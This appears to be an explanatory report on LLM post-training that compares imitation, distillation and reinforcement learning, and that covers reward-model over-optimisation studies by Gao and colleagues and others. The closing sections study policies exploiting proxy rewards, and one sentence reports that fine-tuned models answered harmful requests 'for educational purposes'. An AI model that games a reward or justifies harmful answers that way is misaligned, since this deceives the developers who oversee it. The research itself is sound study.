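
In the researchers' experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, copies did about as well over 500 steps as over 50. But a small language model that had to close open brackets in the right order got worse as the sequences grew longer. The researchers attribute this to the task becoming harder and requiring a more complex network. The demonstrator's parameters grew with the length of the sequences, which supports this explanation only indirectly.

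### Teachers the student can't represent

*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that ran the chess experiments, tested how much it matters whether the student can represent the teacher. To get a teacher that the student could represent, the team trained a copy of the student with reinforcement learning. They also tried teachers from outside the student's model family on two of their three tasks.

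| Test | Task | Student | Outside teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | The dataset's own solutions |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
| DeepScaleR | Competition mathematics | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | None |

A Countdown problem might ask for 24 from the numbers 8, 3, 2 and 1, and one solution is 8 × 3 × (2 − 1). On all three tasks, supervised fine-tuning on the representable teacher's answers brought the student up to the teacher's accuracy. Asking the teacher about the student's own answers didn't improve the student's accuracy or speed up its training. This agrees with Foster and colleagues' theory, and the researchers found no sign of compounding errors.

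The student fell well short after fine-tuning on answers from the outside teachers. It had good answers to copy, since one of those teachers, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, solves more than 95 per cent of GSM8K problems.

However, a teacher that started as a copy of the student probably also writes like the student, which makes its answers easier to learn. The experiments don't separate the effect of this similarity from the effect of whether the student could represent the answers in principle.

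### Copied style without copied ability

An earlier attempt to imitate ChatGPT shows what can happen when student and teacher are poorly matched. In spring 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models had nearly caught up with it. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built such imitations from models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, using up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations posted online and other ChatGPT answers.

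In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after fine-tuning, while ChatGPT scored 31. Its scores on tests of coding and general knowledge did not improve either.

The imitation models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did the same 13 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 81 per cent afterwards. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. When asked about two reinforcement learning algorithms, the best imitation model wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors.

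Gudibande and colleagues argue that a small amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to present information it has already learned. If the teacher's answers contain facts the student has never learned, copying them can even train the student to guess, giving confident answers whether or not it has learned the facts. Adding more imitation data hardly improved the student, but starting from a larger base model helped.

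Part of the failure came from the choice of examples. Fine-tuning the same model on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions raised its score to 27. Format may explain some of this difference, since the test counts only exact matches and a model trained on conversations tends to write more than the bare answer. Even so, ChatGPT's general conversations were a poor way to pass on its knowledge.

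A student can also nearly match a teacher's ability without closely copying its style. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has nearly 700 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its answers. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, their accuracy differed by only 5.5 percentage points. But their answers differed greatly in length, and by 29 points in how often they used the word "wait".

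### Learning from the student's own answers

On-policy distillation, which developers use to merge specialist models, applies DAgger's idea to language models. The student model writes its own answers, and training makes each token more likely if a teacher model assigns it a high probability and less likely if it doesn't. Because the teacher model scores the tokens, people don't have to correct thousands of half-finished answers.

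Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers minimises KL(teacher ‖ student), which penalises the student for giving low probability to any of the teacher's answers, including those it could never have produced. On-policy distillation instead minimises KL(student ‖ teacher), which penalises the student only on answers it generates.

A teacher model might solve a certain kind of problem in one leap 98 per cent of the time. Another 1.9 per cent of its answers are worked out step by step and correct, and the remaining 0.1 per cent are worked out step by step but wrong. The student can work in steps but can't make the leap. Only about two in 100 demonstrations would be both correct and usable by the student, and fine-tuning would mostly train it to imitate the leaps. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own step-by-step answers, and the teacher gives the correct one 19 times the probability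 of the wrong one. If the student can write only these two answers, the KL divergence is smallest when it gives the correct one 95 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this is a real limit on learning from fixed examples. Even if the teacher is always right and the student could be too, the student needs more demonstrations when the answers it can produce are rarer among them. If such answers occur once in 1,000 demonstrations, the student needs about 20 times as many demonstrations as it would if they occurred once in 50. The proof treats the whole answer as a single step, so the result does not depend on compounding errors.

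On-policy distillation works only if the teacher's probabilities favour the right answers among those the student can write. The teacher's probabilities may also favour other features, such as shortness. This does no harm if all the student's good answers are long anyway, but it can push a student that is able to write short, wrong answers towards them.

The choice of teacher therefore matters. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used on-policy distillation to train a 1.5-billion-parameter student from each of two 7-billion-parameter teachers. The student's average accuracy on AIME problems rose from 25.0 to 32.8 per cent with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as the teacher, but only to 27.1 per cent with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Because the experiment did not include ordinary fine-tuning, we can't tell how much of either gain came from using the student's own answers. The researchers rely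 on earlier studies of small students with much larger teachers for their claim that on-policy distillation works better than fine-tuning.

### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

Another criticism of copying is that it teaches a model to repeat its examples instead of learning the underlying rule. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL), supported this with tests in which the rules changed after training. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right".

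The researchers first fine-tuned a Llama model with 11 billion parameters, then gave it either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's accuracy under the changed rules, in per cent.

| Task | At the start | After more fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
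| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Fine-tuning clearly damaged the model's ability to follow new rules. But Chu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning had to start from a fine-tuned model to produce answers in a stable format.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the failure and looked for its cause, using the same card game as well as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The Sokoban model learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", but the test instructions told it to use numbers. When the researchers kept the new instructions but scored the answers by the old ones, success returned almost to its normal level, so the model could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions. The instructions had never changed in training, so the model could succeed there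 without using them.

When Lin and colleagues used random words for the four moves in each training example, the model followed unfamiliar instructions much better. It still did badly on harder puzzles when the examples contained only answers, but it did better when they also included written-out reasoning. With both changes, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these two games.

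Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that stopping too early can also make fine-tuning look worse than it is. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions by a larger model. After one epoch, the model was much better at mathematics but little better, or worse, at other tasks. After eight epochs, its scores had also risen from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent on a programming test and from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent on graduate-level science questions.

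With the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples produced a higher score on AIME problems (61.7 per cent) than one pass over 20,000 (48.0 per cent). But the lower-quality solutions in another mathematics dataset reduced the programming score to 20.4 per cent.

Weaker student models gained little from the training or got worse, even in mathematics. They tended to copy the length of the solutions rather than the reasoning, much like the models trained to imitate ChatGPT. The training also made models more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes".

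Researchers have not settled the dispute. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still treats the gap as real for models that handle images and text and tries to close it by filtering the fine-tuning data. But the later results make it hard to argue that fine-tuning only memorises. In Zhang and colleagues' Countdown test, students that copied a representable teacher did as well as the teacher on problems with larger numbers than any in training, while students that copied the dataset's solutions did much worse. Both groups were trained the same way, so the difference came from the examples.

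Copying and learning from reward also overlap mathematically. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved that fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. As a reward, they used the difference between the probabilities that a fully fine-tuned model and a half-trained version gave to each token. In a wage calculation with a deliberate mistake, the wrong digit received a low reward. Further training on this reward improved the model without any new demonstrations.

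Lin and colleagues, though, got their written-out reasoning from a model they had first trained on each game with reinforcement learning, and they kept only the correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues' representable teachers also came from reinforcement learning. In both cases, copying passed on an ability that another model had first acquired by trying answers and having them scored.

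## What does reinforcement learning add that imitation cannot?

Imitation needs someone who can write a good answer, whereas reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and so needs only a person or program that can recognise a good one. A model can therefore train on problems that no demonstrator has solved, provided it sometimes solves them itself.

### When judging is easier than producing

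*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maze. A learner can judge a route just by checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but to find a route from any starting point, it has to know the right direction at every cell. It should need fewer examples to learn the simple rule for judging routes than to learn all those directions. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap.

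Swamy and colleagues use the gap to explain why training with a reward model, as RLHF does, usually works better in practice than direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on human comparisons, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. RLHF's advantage is puzzling because the reward model is trained on the same comparisons, so it can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any. The researchers also proved that both methods lead to the same policy under ideal conditions.

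They reproduced this by training Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. They trained two policies from the same starting model, with the same human comparisons and the same training algorithm. One policy trained directly on the comparisons. The other wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used only a fraction of the comparisons.

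Longer training did not explain the gap, and nearly tripling the number of posts barely raised the second policy's win rate. But a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy. This suggests that judging a summary takes less ability than writing one.

The researchers then tested two tasks where they expected the advantage to disappear. The first was writing two-word summaries, which is hardly more complicated than judging them, and the advantage shrank to about 1 point. In the second, they replaced the preference judgements with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary follows the wording of one that a person wrote. The advantage vanished in this task, where a judge must know the person's summary to predict the score and could then simply write it out.

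These two results are the best evidence in the paper because the explanation predicted them and several rival explanations did not. But they come from one task and one family of small models, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they failed to refute their hypothesis. When a program checks the output, as with unit tests, there is no need to learn a reward model.

### How much information is in a pass or a fail?

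A score makes fewer demands on the demonstrator than a written answer, but it also contains much less information. Dwarkesh Podcast's *bits per sample* compares the two for an answer that is one token long. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, then seeing the right answer provides

−log₂ p

bits of information. Learning only whether its own answer passed provides, on average, at most

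−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of a right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

When a model succeeds on 1 in 100 attempts, a pass provides 6.6 bits of information. Each fail provides about 0.015 bits, because the model was almost certain to fail anyway. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt. A pass-or-fail result provides more information on average than the correct answer itself only when the model already succeeds more than half the time.

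In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a problem often runs to thousands of tokens, but the model gets only one score at the end. Imitation provides a signal at every token. Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 corresponds to 2.8 bits per token. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gets about 3 bits by dividing an estimate of GPT-4's storage capacity by the number of tokens it trained on. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text provide up to 30,000 bits, while an attempt of the same length provides at most one bit.

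Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) shows where the limit comes from. In the usual policy gradient methods, each update is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction depends only on the answer the model wrote, and the number is the score minus the average, so all the new information about what counts as a good answer comes from that number. A score with 16 equally likely levels could carry four bits instead of one, but a longer answer or a larger model would not raise the limit.

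If reinforcement learning passes on so little information, a model should need very few adjustable parameters to learn it. Schulman and colleagues tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Training an add-on with only 3 million parameters worked as well as training the whole model. In supervised fine-tuning, small add-ons did worse than full training once the dataset was too large for them.

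By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples, could have learned at most 5.3 million bits from that training, less than a megabyte. Thinking Machines claims the limit of one bit per attempt only for policy gradient methods. A method that also trained the model to predict how its environment responds could learn much more from each attempt.

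### Why so few bits go so far

Reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect results within a few hundred or thousand updates, even though it looks very inefficient when measured in bits of information. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argues in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that most of the bits in imitation have nothing to do with the task. A worked solution to an algebra problem contains hundreds of choices of wording, and imitation trains the model to predict all of them, although only a few affect whether the answer is right. In reinforcement learning, the single bit from a pass or fail concerns only the result.

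Millidge notes that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning provides a signal at every token. This may be partly because reinforcement learning subtracts the average score from each answer's score. Suppose a model begins most of its answers with "Let's see", whether they are right or wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right answers make this opening more likely and the wrong ones make it less likely, so the two effects largely cancel. Fine-tuning on the right answers alone leaves in more of this noise, especially if the model trains on the same answers repeatedly. But reinforcement learning also uses the failed attempts, which fine-tuning discards, so the comparison doesn't show that irrelevant bits are the whole problem.

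Millidge calls the argument speculative and offers no measurements. The argument also assumes that the score measures exactly what the developer wants, which is often untrue, since models can find ways to score well without doing what was intended.

Millidge and Schulman discussed the question in September 2026 with Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, in the podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). A Chinese account of the conversation by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), attributes the argument about noise to Millidge. Schulman recalled a similar argument against pretraining from OpenAI's early days. People there suspected that predicting the next token would never lead to intelligence, because the important parts of a text contribute so little to the loss that noise would drown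 them out. Pretraining worked anyway, so irrelevant bits may slow imitation down, but they don't stop it from teaching a model what matters.

Reinforcement learning also depends on how much imitation has already taught the model. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and makes 32 attempts at a problem, all 32 will fail 97 per cent of the time. When they do, every score equals the average, so subtracting the average leaves zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the model succeeds once in ten attempts, all 32 will fail only 3 per cent of the time.

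Before starting reinforcement learning, developers therefore continue training the model by imitation on text that resembles the tasks to come, a stage they call mid-training. Millidge estimated in the discussion that mid-training on large amounts of machine-written reasoning already takes a model about 80 per cent of the way to its final form.

### Does reward create abilities or bring them out?

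If a model can learn only from successes it already has, reinforcement learning might just make it do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p each time,

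pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then did better as the number of attempts rose into the dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. However, models trained on the answers of a stronger teacher model solved problems that their base models couldn't.

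An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose that, in a set of 100 problems, a base model solves each of 60 problems in half its attempts, each of another 30 in 2 per cent of attempts, and the last 10 never. Training raises the success rate to 95 per cent on the first 60 and to 50 per cent on 10 of the 30 hard problems. On the other 20, the rate falls to 0.01 per cent because the model stops using the unusual approaches they require. With one attempt per problem, the average score doubles from 31 to 62. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 90 problems at least once, and the trained model about 70.

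Schulman described a similar narrowing in September: after reinforcement learning, models asked for stories keep returning to the same themes and character names.

Results at very large values of k are hard to interpret because some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64 per cent chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind some of the correct answers by hand. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

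Researchers at NVIDIA replied in *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too few kinds of task. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some kinds of problem on which the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well, training did not widen the range of problems the model could solve, and sometimes narrowed it. The starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, so some of the abilities that reinforcement learning brought out may have come from DeepSeek-R1.

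Both results can be correct, because they cover different tasks and lengths of training, but they leave open what should count as a new ability. In May 2026, Li and Liu proposed a definition in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, based on a model's "accessible support", the behaviours it can produce within a practical budget of attempts, search and training. Training is elicitation if it makes these behaviours more likely, and creation if it brings other behaviours within reach.

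Their argument starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). Physicists use the same formula for systems that balance low energy against disorder, so Li and Liu call this a free-energy view. For two answers a and b, with p₀ as the starting probability and q as the probability after training, it gives

ln(q(a)/q(b)) = ln(p₀(a)/p₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β

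Suppose a model solves a problem correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. With β at 0.2, the best policy is right 13 per cent of the time. Halving β to 0.1 raises this to 96 per cent. Training has only reweighted an answer the model could already give, though the jump looks like a sudden new ability. If the correct answer starts at one in a billion, the same β of 0.1 leaves it at about two in 100,000. These figures are also the ideal result given by the formula. In practice, the model has to produce the correct answer before training can reward it.

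Li and Liu distinguish answers in the "tail", which are rare but turn up in repeated sampling, from answers behind a "barrier", which require a series of unlikely steps. To cross a barrier, a model needs something more, such as search, tools, interaction with an environment or new information. The name of the training method doesn't determine whether a model gains a new ability, because fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can create one, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the starting policy may only elicit one the model already has.

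The boundary between eliciting a behaviour and creating one depends on how many attempts are allowed, as Li and Liu acknowledge. An answer that appears once in 5,000 attempts is accessible to someone who can make 100,000 attempts, but practically inaccessible to someone who can make only 100. Eliciting existing behaviours can also add up to creating a new one. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time, it will complete the solution once in 10 billion attempts, which puts it out of reach. If training on easier problems first raises each step to 90 per cent, the model will succeed in about 35 per cent of attempts, even though each stage of training only made an existing behaviour more common.

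Self-play works in a similar way, because an opponent of about equal strength keeps the chance of winning near 50 per cent, where each result provides the most information. Dwarkesh Podcast presents AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an exception to its general expectation that reinforcement learning brings out existing abilities. AlphaGo's 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol used a strategy that the program had not learned from people.

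With smaller budgets, reinforcement learning seems more often to draw out abilities the model already has than to add new ones. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes runs on one or a few processors and titles one chapter "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". Verma stabilised the training of a 14-billion-parameter model on repairing bugs across whole software projects, but the model still didn't learn, and Verma switched to on-policy distillation from a teacher.

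A better test would also vary the pretraining, because without control over the pretraining text it is hard to tell whether a skill is new or was already in the text. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, note that researchers mostly study reinforcement learning separately from pretraining. This leaves open how model size and pretraining data affect what reinforcement learning can achieve.

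### Mathematics that nobody had written down

By 2026, AI systems were producing results that can't have been in their training text. In an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown, Patel (2026) refers to a "current explosion of maths progress". In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported. In October, OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus, and published a version of the proof that a computer can check.

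The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a clear example of an answer that is easier to judge than to produce. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in July 2026 that checking it is extremely quick, but that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find it. Because the conjecture had been open for decades, nobody could have supplied the answer for a model to imitate, though anyone who knew some algebra could verify it.

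These results refute the idea that a language model can only repeat what people have written. They are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning was responsible, because a model trained only to imitate can combine ideas from different people, and a new proof may rest entirely on published methods. Systems can also make many attempts at a problem and discard the failures, which improves the results without changing the model.

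Brute force was so unlikely to find the Jacobian counterexample that something must have narrowed the search, but that could have been pretraining, reinforcement learning, the people directing the model or a combination. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give the same problem to the model as it was before reinforcement learning, with the same tools and number of attempts. Outsiders can't do this, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released those earlier versions or described their training in full.

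## What happens to real quality when a reward model is optimised too hard?

Researchers at OpenAI observed over-optimisation with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They optimised a range of policies against one reward model to varying degrees, then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse. Eventually the reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

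Fitting a precise curve with human judges would be very expensive, because neighbouring policies differ so slightly that it takes many judgements to tell them apart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a model in place of people.

### A reward model in place of people

Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, where Ouyang and colleagues had trained it on human comparisons. Policies wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons, of which the researchers kept 10,000 for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They scaled the gold scores so that 0 was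 the starting policy's average and 1 was one standard deviation above it.

According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses this setup, the gold model is larger than the proxies to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some of the answers that best-of-n sampling chose using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

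| n | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 selected the right answer, but larger samples replaced it with wrong ones that the proxy scored higher. The gold scores jump up and down because they come from a single question, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

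### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For small changes in the policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. For example, if a policy starts with even odds on two answers, raising one to 55 per cent produces a KL divergence of 0.005. Moving twice as far, to 60 per cent, produces 0.020.

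For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, let u be the share of the starting policy's answers that the proxy scores below a given answer. Best-of-n returns that answer if one of the n draws produces it and the other n − 1 all score lower. Its probability is therefore n × uⁿ⁻¹ times its probability under the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (the average of ln u). The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

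Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.64, best-of-1,000 has 5.9 and best-of-60,000 has 10.0. The formula depends on the number of samples and not on their scores, so an excellent reward model and a useless one move the policy equally far for the same number of samples.

### Two curves with a peak

Gao and colleagues found that one formula described the gold reward R under best-of-n sampling and a slightly different one described it under reinforcement learning:

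best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

The constant a describes how quickly optimisation improves the answers at first, and b describes how strongly further optimisation offsets that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b exp(a/b − 1).

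With a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are round numbers chosen for illustration, the best-of-n law gives this curve:

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers. After the peak, the gold reward falls slowly as computation increases, and n has to grow 400-fold to lose a third of the gain. Under this law, the gold reward returns to zero at twice the d of the peak, which would take about 24 million answers per prompt. Beyond that, the chosen answers would be worse than ones picked at random.

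For reinforcement learning, take a = 0.6 and b = 0.25. The gold reward then peaks at a d of 4.06, or a KL divergence of 16, and the peak is about as high as in the best-of-n example. The gold reward returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that d. The KL divergences of 16 here and 4 for best-of-n are only illustrative, but Gao and colleagues did find that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to spoil them. Best-of-n only chooses among answers that the starting policy already gives, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy at every step, and some of the changes may have nothing to do with reward. The same KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When gold scores were compared at equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a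 higher peak.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and the gold scores followed its prediction when they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000. This 60-fold increase in n raised d by only 30 per cent, from 2.43 to 3.16. The law for reinforcement learning has weaker support, since they chose its form after seeing all the data. That law also can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

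No simple formula fitted the proxy scores well, but they kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to d. A developer who watches only the proxy score therefore cannot tell that the gold reward has peaked.

### Larger reward models, more comparisons and larger policies

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every size, while b fell smoothly as size increased. Small changes in b have a large effect on the peak because b appears inside an exponential. In the example above, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 16 to 55 and raises its height from 1.0 to 1.5.

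With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, reward models of every size did hardly better than guessing, and optimising against them brought little improvement. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. A few repeated passes over the same data work well in pretraining, but they hardly helped here. Going from one pass over 2,000 comparisons to four lowered the average loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave much better gold scores.

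The threshold of 2,000 may be specific to this setup. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger reward models did not pass it much sooner, and they mention that other experiments inside OpenAI had found otherwise. Above the threshold, they found no law for the amount of feedback as clean as the one for reward model size.

They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because its answers were better to begin with. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, although one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner. However, the comparison covers only two sizes.

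### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether over-optimisation also occurs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model to exploit. They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Each method has a constant β that limits how far the policy moves, and they tried seven values. Their gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

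The win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the starting model, as the gold reward had with a separate reward model. Policies trained with a low β, which let them move far, usually did best after seeing only a quarter of the comparisons and got worse during the rest of the first epoch. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to over-optimisation, and showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

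The reinforcement learning law from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. These experiments therefore support the hump but don't show which formula describes it.

A direct method can over-optimise because the policy acts as its own reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward that a trained policy implies:

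r(y) = β ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + a constant for the prompt

DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict the human choices. In a direct method like this, a larger policy is also a larger reward model. This would explain why larger policies did better here, although policy size made little difference to over-optimisation in the earlier experiments.

The comparisons also leave much of the policy undetermined. For example, a model might start with three equally likely answers. Two labellers disagree about which of the first two is better, and nobody judges the third. DPO's loss is lowest when the first two answers are equally likely. A policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 50, 50 and 0 per cent achieves this, but so does one that gives them 10, 10 and 80 per cent, with most of the probability on the answer nobody judged. In a small artificial environment with a single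 comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy with which the implied rewards predicted human choices was closely related to the quality of the summaries, so these usual measures of training progress gave little warning of a decline. *RePO* (2025) found the same rise and fall in win rates judged by GPT-4 for another direct method, using the newer models Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

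### Newer models and other judges

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the synthetic experiment with a gold model based on Llama 3 8B and proxies of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning again raised the proxy reward, but the gold reward eventually fell.

Another experiment used no gold reward model. Instead, GPT-4o compared the answers while imitating a human judge. The policy beat its starting version in 50.8 per cent of comparisons after 79 training steps and in 46.8 per cent after 158. The direction agrees with the other experiments, but the initial gain is too small to be strong evidence of a peak, and GPT-4o's judgements may differ from a person's.

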